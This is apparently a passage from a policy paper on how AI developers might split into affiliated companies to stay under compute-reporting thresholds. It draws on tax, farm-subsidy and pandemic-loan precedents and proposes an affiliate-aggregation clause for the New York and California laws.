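Japanese law did little to stop them. Tax officials counted a new company with its parent only if the parent had paid for the shares with property instead of cash and related parties closely held the company. Even then, a company in a different industry from its parent could soon count separately. The American rule of 1951 also missed companies whose parents had paid cash for the shares. The German draft required businesses to be similar, so it could have missed companies in different industries. Onji's figures therefore cover groups under a rule that was easy to avoid, and they don't show how many would split under a strict one.

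*Using small businesses for individual tax planning* (Engel Goetz, Agostini and colleagues, 2018) found that people in Chile with high incomes were more likely to own several businesses that used tax rules meant for small firms. After the government tightened one set of these rules, reported income from businesses using that set fell by 10 to 15 percent, and their owners' total taxable income rose by 4 to 7 percent. The rise suggests that the owners had been using the businesses to avoid tax. But the figures would be the same if they had only moved income among businesses they already owned, so this is weaker evidence of splitting than Onji's.

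### American farms and the $50,000 limit

In the 1980s the US government supported farmers' incomes when crop prices were low, but paid no more than $50,000 a year to each "person". A corporation counted as a separate person if no shareholder owned more than half of it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, investigated how farms used this rule.

For GAO's *Farm Payments* (1987), auditors drew a random sample of 1,800 people and entities that first received payments between 1984 and 1986, and asked county offices how each had joined the program. They counted a new recipient as avoiding the payment limit if it came from a reorganization and someone else on the same farm had received at least $40,000 the year before. They then estimated national totals from the sample.

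| Year | Recipients of $40,000 or more in the previous year | New recipients from reorganizations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4,306 | About 1,400 |
| 1985 | 14,356 | About 1,900 |
| 1986 | 28,678 | About 5,700 |

More farms reorganized as more of them approached the limit. The auditors did not try to prove why any farm reorganized, and they did not compare these farms with farms far below the limit, some of which must also have reorganized for ordinary reasons. Their method still comes closer than Onji's to observing splits, because the county offices had records of each farm.

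In one family, a father and his five adult children counted as six persons and could receive up to $300,000. In 1986 they formed 15 corporations, one for every possible pair of family members, with each member of the pair owning exactly half. The corporations counted as 15 new persons, which raised the family's limit to $1,050,000. GAO pointed out that only one of the 15 would have counted if officials could have combined companies at "50 percent or more" common ownership instead of "more than 50 percent".

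The current US test for sister companies would not cover these corporations either. It requires common owners to hold more than half of each company, and any two of these corporations shared at most one owner, who held exactly half of each. Two founders who each owned half of several laboratories, with a different partner in each, could use the same gap in a compute law.

Congress tightened the farm rules in 1987, and a House committee expected this to save $215 million over two years. According to GAO (1991), the Department of Agriculture later put the saving for 1989 at only $3.4 million. The saving was small mainly because Congress had let farmers reorganize again before the deadline, as long as their total payments did not increase.

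The department's inspector general reviewed 52 farms and found 12 that would have lost money under the new rules. All 12 rearranged their ownership and kept their payments. The largest would have lost $700,000 of its $1.4 million in payments, so it divided itself among 35 persons, most of them corporations. Trusts for relatives, employees, churches and a youth organization owned many of the shares. The inspector general did not choose the 52 farms at random, so we can't tell from them how common this was, but they suggest that a compute law should not give developers a long time to rearrange their companies before counting begins.

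### Hotel loans in the pandemic

The US Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 gave small businesses loans that the government would forgive if they spent the money mainly on wages. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the program, normally adds up the employees and revenue of affiliated companies when deciding whether a business is small. As the law firm Paul Hastings explained, Congress waived this rule for hotels and restaurants, so the 500-employee limit applied to each location separately.

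Three listed companies tied to the Texas hotel owner Monty Bennett became the program's largest borrowers. Ashford Inc. advised the other two, Ashford Hospitality Trust and Braemar Hotels & Resorts. Senator Chuck Schumer wrote in a letter that the network had 130 hotels and more than $2 billion in yearly revenue (Senate Democrats, 2020). A single business could borrow at most $10 million, but the network filed over 100 separate applications.

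It applied for $126 million in total. The Associated Press (2020) calculated from securities filings that the companies had received $69 million by April 26. A few days later, the Washington Post counted $76 million, as reported in the Texas Tribune's *A prominent Texas man's network of hotels got millions in taxpayer loans* (2020). Ashford Hospitality Trust and Braemar alone disclosed at least 50 loans worth more than $45 million, according to *Two Luxury Hotel Operators Get 50 Paycheck Protection Loans*, by the campaign group Accountable.US.

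In a statement on Hotel Online, Ashford denied using a loophole and said that Congress had designed the program to give each hotel its own loan. The text of the waiver supports this. Congress had removed the affiliation rule on purpose, so the network did not need to evade it.

The SBA then limited each corporate group to $20 million, even if the waiver covered its businesses, the law firm Proskauer reported. On May 2 the network announced it would return all the money and blamed changes in the rules, according to the Texas Tribune's *Dallas-based hotel group to return $76 million in disaster loans* (2020).

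Businesses shared the new limit if a common parent owned a majority of each. If no parent owned a majority of each of the three Ashford companies, each company could have had its own $20 million limit, even though Ashford Inc. advised the other two. Similarly, P's contract with C would not be enough to group them together under a majority-ownership test.

These loans are evidence about only one network, with no comparison group. The money arrived within weeks of the law's passage, so the companies were almost certainly using hotels and subsidiaries they already had. The episode therefore shows how easily a business can use existing divisions to get around a limit, not that businesses will create new companies to do so. An AI developer might already have several companies for ordinary reasons, such as joint ventures, and find that each is below a compute threshold without reorganizing anything.

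### Few firms, obvious attempts and legal tools

Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so they expect splitting to be obvious and existing legal tools to work well against it.

The hotel loans support the claim that splitting can be detected. Reporters could add up the network's borrowing from public filings within weeks, and the publicity made the loans embarrassing to keep. But officials can see a split and still be unable to stop it, as in the Dutch property cases. The Department of Agriculture had to approve every reorganization that added a person to a farm, so it could see how the family had formed its 15 corporations. The law still required it to treat each corporation as a separate person.

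Officials also made mistakes. GAO reported that it and the inspector general had found improper approvals in more than 20 percent of the cases they reviewed. In one case, a management firm leased land to 28 investors, two of them ten years old, and raised its payment limit from $50,000 to $1.4 million. Officials disallowed the increase only after GAO's auditors gave them more information.

Some legal tools would help more than others. One of the veil-piercing cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), involved a New York taxi business split into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this split alone did not make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

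Substantive consolidation, which merges the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy, is also hard to obtain. The appeals court in *In re Owens Corning* (2005) refused to allow it and called it a last resort.

Labor law offers a better example. Officials can treat several companies as a single employer if the companies form an "integrated enterprise". This depends on how far they share operations, management, control of labor relations and ownership. In 1965 the Supreme Court accepted this approach for a group of radio stations whose combined revenue was large enough to bring them within the National Labor Relations Board's jurisdiction. P's companies would probably meet a similar test in the shared-model variant, because they work on one model under a common plan. The control tests in banking law would cover A, B and C.

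But labor and bank regulators can use these tests because their rules or statutes provide for them. A court might not read either test into a compute law that mentions only an "individual or entity".

Courts may also treat businesses that are run together as separate. In the United Kingdom, a business must register for value-added tax once its sales pass a threshold, and Tax Adviser's *Better together?* describes two cases in which owners persuaded tribunals that they ran separate businesses below it. In one, the hairdressers Mr and Mrs Belcher had filed a tax return as a partnership, but the judge found "no conscious intention to run a single business in a partnership". An AI developer is a very different business from a family salon, but it could make the same argument if the outcome depended on what its owners intended.

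New South Wales introduced payroll-tax grouping rules in 1975 to stop businesses from spreading their workers across several entities so that each could claim its own threshold, according to Revenue NSW's *Commissioner's Practice Note 009*. The rules can apply even if nobody set up the companies to avoid tax, and the use of common employees can be enough to form a group. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the law has ways to deal with splitting, but the more reliable ones are those that lawmakers or regulators adopted in advance.

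### What an AI developer would gain and pay

The evidence on splitting comes from trucking groups and farms, so whether it applies to AI developers depends on how similar their incentives are. A farm family could gain $750,000 a year by filling in forms, whereas an AI developer would mainly avoid paperwork and scrutiny.

The duties a developer could avoid by splitting are fairly light under current state laws, and even a repeated violation in New York carries a penalty of at most $3 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. If splitting added 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million project, it would cost the developer $5 million, more than the maximum New York penalty. The European Union can impose larger fines, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a developer that would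 have complied with the rules doesn't save those amounts by escaping the rules.

Some benefits of avoiding the law are harder to estimate in dollars. A developer not covered by the law can keep its incidents and safety plans to itself, and a private company may also avoid disclosing its owners. These benefits would grow if the duties became stricter. If the federal government could block unsafe models, as the Senate negotiators' draft would allow, avoiding the law could be worth all the revenue from a model that officials might otherwise block.

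The cost of splitting depends mostly on whether the companies train separately or are separate only on paper. In the shared-model variant, A, B, C and D can rent the same chips in turn, each passing the unfinished model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to the next. One company could employ the engineers and supply them to the others under contract. The business would have to pay for lawyers and new contracts, and perhaps tax on the transfers, but it could still train one large model.

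But sharing so much would leave contracts, staff records and transfers of weights that would help a regulator show the companies were acting together. P could make the companies harder to connect by giving each its own chips, staff and research program, but then it would lose much of the advantage of pooling them. If each company trained a separate model, P would also give up the more capable model it could have trained with 1.6×10^26 FLOP. Few developers would accept these losses just to avoid filing reports.

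Outside investors make splitting harder. A listed company generally has to disclose its significant subsidiaries and its large dealings with related parties, so it could hardly move a frontier training run to its founder's own company unnoticed. Its shareholders would also object if the model belonged to a company they had no stake in. A private developer with a few cooperative investors would face less resistance, and the public might never see its contracts.

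### Which developers would be most tempted

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only two with more than 10^26. Both counts have almost certainly risen since. For the end of 2028, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 percent ranges). These figures count models, and one developer can release several.

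Splitting is easiest for a developer slightly above a threshold. If a law counts only the operations each company performs itself, a business that needs 1.2×10^26 FLOP can stay under 10^26 by dividing the training between two companies. Larger training runs require more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that average training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. A developer that started exactly at the threshold and kept up with that growth would need 16 to 25 companies two years later.

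The five to ten firms at the frontier are therefore the least likely to split, and regulators and reporters would watch them most closely. Lesser-known developers near a fixed threshold are more likely to split, and there may be many of them by 2028. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would leave fewer models to watch. The median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

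Developers near a compute threshold also have easier options than splitting, such as shortening the training run slightly or choosing a favorable way to count its compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that disputes over how to measure compute, such as whether to include the production of synthetic data, may tempt companies to keep their models just below the line. A developer at 1.1×10^26 FLOP could fall below a 10^26 threshold by cutting its total by 10 percent, without forming a new company.

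A business could fall below a developer-level threshold by moving whole projects into separate companies, which wouldn't weaken any of its models. A small reduction in one training run would rarely be enough. A developer that spent $1.6 billion a year could put its language models in one company and its video models in another, each spending $800 million, much as Japanese groups separated their transport divisions. Without an affiliate clause, Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would cover neither company. Each could keep its own staff and chips and train its models as before, so a regulator would find less evidence of joint work than in the shared-model variant. Here too, splitting is most practical near the threshold, since a developer that spent $20 billion a year would need at least 20 companies.

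## Writing an aggregation test into a compute-reporting rule

The California and New York laws already use the phrase "together with its affiliates", but only for revenue. If a drafter added the phrase to the definition of a frontier developer, the test would be whether a person and its affiliates together have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train one model. P's business would then reach 1.6×10^26 FLOP in the shared-model variant, provided that all four companies qualify as affiliates.

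The change would not burden people who fine-tune models released by unaffiliated developers. If a startup adds 10^22 FLOP to a downloaded model that none of its affiliates trained, its total for that model would be 10^22 FLOP.

But the phrase depends on a good definition of "affiliate". Neither law defines control, and neither addresses a company that has two equal owners or changes owners during training.

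### One model or a whole year of training

A model-level threshold should count all the compute the group used on the model, including on earlier versions. If A trains a model with 7×10^25 FLOP and D later develops it further with 4×10^25, the total for the new version is 1.1×10^26 FLOP. The definition of a frontier model refers to modifications "the developer applies", and should instead say "the developer or an affiliate".

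Deciding whether to count work by unrelated companies is harder. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads SB 53 as including the compute behind a base model that someone else released. A company that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen would then need a compute figure that Alibaba had not disclosed, and Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service. Curl suggests counting all the compute in a model's history but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would leave out Airbnb, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. Counting only affiliates' work avoids most of the difficulty of tracing compute, because companies under common control can look up one another's records.

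A developer-level threshold would instead add up all the training a group does in a period, which is the only way to cover the separate-models variant. The period should be any twelve consecutive months, because with calendar years a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP from October to March could count as 6×10^25 in each year.

The threshold would also have to be higher than 10^26 FLOP. A business that trained fifty weather models with 2.5×10^24 FLOP each would total 1.25×10^26, though each model is one-fortieth the size of the models the state laws aim at. Record-keeping would be heavier too. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run and omit test runs, but a count of all training in a year would have to include them.

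Legislators should probably count affiliates' compute toward the model-level threshold first, because that closes a gap in a law they have already chosen. A developer-level threshold changes the law's target from powerful models to large developers, so they should debate it separately.

### Which companies count as affiliates

If the test is more than 50 percent of the votes, most developers could identify their affiliates from their share registers. If it covers individual owners as well as companies, it groups A, B and D, for a total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But P could take B out of the group by selling 29 percent of B, which would leave P with exactly half. A and D would then total only 8×10^25 FLOP.

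A test of control in fact would keep B in the group as long as P chose what B trained, and it would add C. Developers would find the result harder to predict, and a regulator would have to read contracts to apply the test.

A compute law can combine the two. Holding more than half of a company's votes would make it an affiliate, whether or not the owner used them. Holding more than half of its value, but not of its votes, would create a presumption of affiliation that a passive investor could rebut. Below those levels, a company would be an affiliate only if the regulator showed that someone else could decide which models it trains. This control test is narrower than the one in securities law, which looks at power over management and policies. It covers C but not investors like Amazon and Google, as long as they only supply money and chips.

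Investors often have vetoes, and the law should distinguish between them. A right to block any purchase above $100 million could stop a large training run, but it doesn't let the investor choose which model to train. A right to approve each training run comes much closer to control.

The test should count foreign affiliates' compute. If C were in Ireland and D in Singapore, a domestic test would count at most 8×10^25 FLOP, and the group could avoid the law by moving two companies abroad. Counting a foreign company's compute does not require the state to regulate that company. New York's Act, as printed in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A rule could keep that limit and still count operations performed anywhere. If a foreign affiliate refused to give its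 figures, the regulator would need authority to use a reasonable estimate, because otherwise the group could avoid the threshold by withholding them.

### A company with two equal owners

Suppose two unrelated groups, G and H, each own half of a company, J, which used 8×10^25 FLOP in a year. G used another 3×10^25 FLOP of its own, and H used 7×10^25. The law has a developer-level threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

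| How the law counts J | G's total | H's total | Who exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full for both owners | 1.1×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | Both |
| In proportion to ownership | 7×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | H |
| For the controlling owner only, if G controls J | 1.1×10^26 | 7×10^25 | G |
| For the controlling owner only, if H controls J | 3×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | H |
| For the controlling owner only, if neither controls J | 3×10^25 | 7×10^25 | Neither |

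The same arithmetic applies to a model-level threshold if J trains a model and one of J's owners then continues the training. If G adds its 3×10^25 FLOP to J's model, the model's total is 1.1×10^26, but G has to report only if J's compute counts in full.

Proportional counting would let P's business escape reporting entirely, even though it looks fair and assigns each operation only once. P would count all of A, 79 percent of B and 49 percent of C, for a total of about 9.1×10^25 FLOP. Starting from the founder doesn't help, because the founder's indirect shares of A, B and C, plus all of D, come to about 9.5×10^25 FLOP.

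Counting only for the controlling owner works well when one owner runs the company, for example through a casting vote on the board. When the owners can act only together, this method assigns J to nobody, so each owner should count J in full. The two totals in the first row add up to 2.6×10^26 FLOP, although the companies performed only 1.8×10^26. This double counting does no harm in a threshold test, but a regulator publishing national totals would have to subtract it.

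Full counting for joint owners would also cover a founder who owns half of several laboratories, each with a different partner, as the farm family did with its 15 corporations. The founder shares control of every laboratory, so would count the compute of all of them.

The law should state that G and H do not become affiliates of each other by sharing J. Otherwise each would have to count the other's training as well, and one joint project could bring two competitors into the same group.

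### A laboratory sold midway through training

Suppose a group sells a laboratory that has completed 6×10^25 FLOP of a planned 1.1×10^26 FLOP training run, and the buyer finishes the run. If each owner counts only the operations performed while it owned the laboratory, the seller counts 6×10^25 FLOP and the buyer counts 5×10^25. Neither owner's count would exceed the threshold, even though the compute used to train the model does.

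Under a model-level threshold, the earlier compute should therefore stay with the model when it is sold. The buyer would count all 1.1×10^26 FLOP and take on the duties from the day of the sale. The seller would already have been a frontier developer when training began, because it intended to use more than the threshold amount. The sale would end the seller's duties for later events, but it would still have to report incidents that occurred while it owned the model and give the buyer the training records.

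The result changes if the seller had planned to stop at 9×10^25 FLOP. The seller would never have been a frontier developer, and the buyer would become one when it decided to continue training to 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

A developer can also sell the unfinished model without the laboratory, so the rule should cover both kinds of sale. New York requires a disclosure statement to be renewed when a frontier model changes owner, but that requirement would not cover this sale, because a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP is not yet a frontier model. Downloading a released model is different from buying an unfinished one, because the original developer keeps the model and anyone else can download it too.

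A developer-level threshold needs a simpler method, which counts each operation toward whoever controlled the laboratory on the day it was performed. If the seller used another 5×10^25 FLOP elsewhere that year, its total is 1.1×10^26. A buyer that used another 4×10^25 elsewhere has a total of 9×10^25. Counting the seller's 6×10^25 toward the buyer as well would raise the buyer's total to 1.5×10^26, much of it from training the buyer had no part in.

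### Who files, who pays and who supplies the figures

Whoever controls the group should file one report or name an affiliate to do it, much as a parent company acts for its US tax group. In the example group, the founder controls both P and D and would probably name P. If the founder named nobody, the regulator could choose. P should be liable for the full fine, while B and C should be liable only for their own figures.

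P can get figures from A and B because it elects their boards, and it can write a reporting duty into its contract with C. It has no right to demand anything from D. The law should therefore require every affiliate to answer the filer within a fixed time, and to warn the filer before starting a run above, say, 10^25 FLOP. Small affiliates would then have little to do, and the filer would learn of large runs before they start.

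Some affiliates will have good reasons to keep their plans from the filer. J, for example, might not want G and H to know what it is training. It could send its figures directly to the regulator, which would tell each owner only whether that owner's total exceeded the threshold. G could still infer something about J's compute from that answer. If G has used 3×10^25 FLOP and learns that its total exceeds 10^26, it knows that J used more than 7×10^25, though an owner with half of the shares will usually know that much already.

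Employees may be the first to notice that a group has left a laboratory out of its compute total. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers when they report serious dangers or violations (Goodwin, 2025). But if each company in a divided business falls below the threshold, its staff don't work for a frontier developer and so lack that protection. An aggregation rule should extend the protection to the staff of every affiliate, including those who report that a total is wrong.

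Cloud companies' customer records could provide an independent check on reported totals. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A regulator could use such records to see what each named customer bought, but would also need the group's own report to know which customers to count together.

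### Arrangements made mainly to avoid the threshold

Tests of motive have worked poorly in tax law, as the surtax exemptions and the Dutch property cases showed. A compute law should use a motive test only for arrangements that the ownership and control tests miss.

The regulator would first identify a transaction and show that the group's total would have exceeded the threshold without it. The developer would then have to show that it had a substantial reason for the transaction other than avoiding the law. If it could not, the regulator would count the compute as if the transaction had never happened. Putting this second burden on the developer matters because the developer knows why it acted and has the documents.

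For example, P might sell all its shares in B to the founder's friend a month before training begins, give B no orders during the run, and buy the shares back a month after it ends. Neither the ownership test nor the control test would link B to P during the run. Because of the timing and the repurchase, the regulator could add B's 4×10^25 FLOP back to P's total unless P had a convincing explanation. If P instead sold the shares permanently to raise money, B's compute would stay out of P's total.

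The rule needs one exception, for a developer that avoids the threshold by actually using less compute, such as by cutting a planned run from 1.1×10^26 FLOP to 9.5×10^25. Any law with a threshold has to allow developers to stay below it this way.

### A sample clause

The following wording is an illustration, not part of any law or bill. It uses a model-level threshold.

> *Illustration*
>
> (1) A person is a frontier developer if the person and its affiliates together have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train one model, including earlier versions of it.
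>
> (2) Operations count if an affiliate performed them while it was an affiliate. Earlier operations also count if the person or an affiliate has acquired the model or the company that trained it.
>
> (3) Two persons are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both, directly or through others. A person controls a company if the person
> (a) holds more than half of its votes;
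> (b) holds more than half of its value, unless the person shows that it has no say in training; or
> (c) can decide, by contract or any other means, which models the company trains.
>
> (4) If several persons can make that decision only together, each counts all of the company's operations. This does not by itself make them affiliates of one another.
>
> (5) Operations count wherever a company performs them.
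>
> (6) The person who controls the group must file, or name an affiliate to file. Every affiliate must give its figures to the filer or to the regulator.
>
> (7) The regulator may disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to keep a total below the threshold and the person shows no other substantial reason for it. Using fewer operations is not such an arrangement.

For a developer-level threshold, the drafter could replace "to train one model, including earlier versions of it" with "to train models in any twelve consecutive months", raise the amount, and delete the second sentence of paragraph 2.

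Paragraph 3(c) is the main addition because it covers C. Paragraph 3 also covers D, since "person" includes the founder. Both paragraphs would need regulations with examples, especially on when a veto becomes a power to decide.

### The example group under every test

The table assumes that the companies meet each regime's nationality requirements and that P makes any election or agreement the regime requires.

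| Test | A | B | C | D | Combined compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consolidated return | Yes | No | No | No | 4×10^25 | No |
| Dutch fiscal unity | Yes | No | No | No | 4×10^25 | No |
| German income-tax group | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8×10^25 | No |
| German VAT group, if P runs A and B | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8×10^25 | No |
| Germany's abandoned rule on fragmentation | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | At least 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
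| Dutch option for companies with five related entities | No | No | No | No | 4×10^25 each | No |
| US controlled group, 1969 to 2004 | Yes | No | No | No | 4×10^25 | No |
| US controlled group since 2004 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 8×10^25 | No |
| Section 52(a) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8×10^25 | No |
| More than half, for subsidiaries and sister companies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Export-control Affiliates Rule, if only P is listed | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8×10^25 | No |
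| Bank Holding Company Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Accounting control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Control under securities law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.6×10^26 | Yes |
| New York's "acting in concert", shared model only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.6×10^26 | Yes |
| Proportional counting through P | 100% | 79% | 49% | No | 9.1×10^25 | No |
| Sample clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.6×10^26 | Yes |

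The total exceeds 10^26 FLOP only if the test traces ownership to an individual, which adds D, or counts control without votes, which adds C. In the separate-models variant, these totals matter only under a developer-level threshold. The sample clause as written would not cover that variant, because no model is trained with more than 4×10^25 FLOP.

### Objections

Developers can fairly complain that "can decide which models the company trains" is vague. The regulator could address much of this by issuing advance rulings within a fixed time, binding as long as the facts stayed the same. The law could also excuse wrong answers given in good faith. New York's Act already excuses misleading statements about risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Rulings need staff, however, and Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight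 office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act lets the state charge the office's costs to large frontier developers instead of taxpayers.

The burden on investors depends heavily on whether the threshold applies to each model or to a developer's total compute. Suppose a fund holds most of the votes in thirty startups, and each trains a model with 4×10^24 FLOP. The fund has nothing to report under a model-level threshold, but its total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP exceeds a developer-level threshold of 10^26, even if the startups have never shared any code. A developer-level law could exempt an investor whose companies share no models, staff or research and make their own training decisions. P would not qualify for this exemption because it directs what its laboratories do.

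Universities often train models together. If twelve of them each contributed 10^25 FLOP to an open research model, the total would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI, along with the Empire AI research consortium. A university in Massachusetts is not exempt, even if its model operates in New York. Many large universities have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they could fall into the upper tier. Any rule that adds up partners' compute should extend the research exemption to universities elsewhere, but not to a company that takes over their model and sells it.

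Compute figures can also be trade secrets, since they help competitors guess what a laboratory is planning. Both states let developers redact published documents, and New York requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. New York's Act also exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, but not ownership statements. A regulator that asked for affiliates' compute in those statements would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets in the state's public-records law, so a separate exemption would be better. Secure sharing between states may be easier to arrange. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators.

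Some ventures are independent of their owners. P might own 79 percent of B but have promised to leave its research alone. A promise that P can withdraw should not count for much, because P could keep it until the regulator had decided and then break it. This is a small problem under a model-level threshold, which adds B's compute to P's only if both work on the same model, in which case B's work on that model is not independent of P's. This is another reason to begin with the model-level clause. A developer-level law would need a way for B to prove its independence, perhaps through a long-term agreement that P could not end alone.

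### What New York and California could do now

New York has more power to act without a new statute. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority broad.

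The safest use of section 1429 would be to explain words already in the Act. A rule could state that companies training one model under a common plan are a "group of persons acting in concert", and specify which of them must file. It could also define control for identifying affiliates. In the shared-model variant, these two steps would have most of the sample clause's effect.

The disclosure statement must contain whatever the office requires, so the office could also use it to request a list of affiliates and the training compute of each. Under section 1429, the office could impose further reporting requirements on smaller frontier developers too, but the Act's main penalties would not apply to them if they did not comply.

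A rule that put "together with its affiliates" into the compute test would be riskier, because New York's courts do not let agencies make the legislature's policy choices. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's indoor smoking rules, partly because lawmakers had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. A rule that added up compute across separate models would almost certainly fail, since the Act requires a single model above 10^26 operations. The office can instead recommend an amendment in its annual reports, which start January 1, 2028.

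New York is already preparing to enforce the Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for large frontier developers and is due by January 1, 2027. The Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17. A rule on companies acting in concert would be most useful early, before developers settle on their own interpretations of the Act.

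Under state law, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which would have to pass them, although Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the three definitions the department must review, which include "frontier developer" but not "affiliate". The department could therefore propose adding affiliates' compute to the definition of "frontier developer" and defining control in the same sentence.

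The department must weigh early certainty, simplicity and outside verification, and all three favor a majority-of-votes test over control in fact. A reasonable proposal would put the majority test first and limit control in fact to power over training, with examples. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow, so a federal law without an aggregation rule could make the proposal harder to defend.

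The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the department reviewed only public comments received before June 1, 2026. The official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed report as of August. Anyone who missed the comment deadline can try to influence the report due a year later.

### What the clause still misses

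The sample clause does not combine the compute of companies that have no common owner and no common plan. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company downloads it and trains it with another 4×10^25. Training the final model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, as much as A, B and C would use together, but each company counts only its own share. Curl worries about a related gap, in which application developers such as Cursor and Harvey offer near-frontier abilities by fine-tuning open models without becoming frontier developers.

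The European rule of thumb for modifiers would cover the second company, because it added half as much compute as the original model used, and the cutoff is one third. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 FLOP. That would not help here, because the original was below the threshold and so was not covered. Both approaches also fail if five unrelated companies each add a small amount of compute to the previous company's release.

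Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a similar gap. A group might train a teacher with 9×10^25 FLOP and a student with 2×10^25. Unless the law treats the teacher as an earlier version of the student, the two totals stay separate and both are below 10^26. Curl suggests that California may need to include the teacher's compute. A group could easily count the compute for its own teacher, and a drafter could add that requirement to paragraph 1. When the teacher belongs to someone else, the student's developer may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it.
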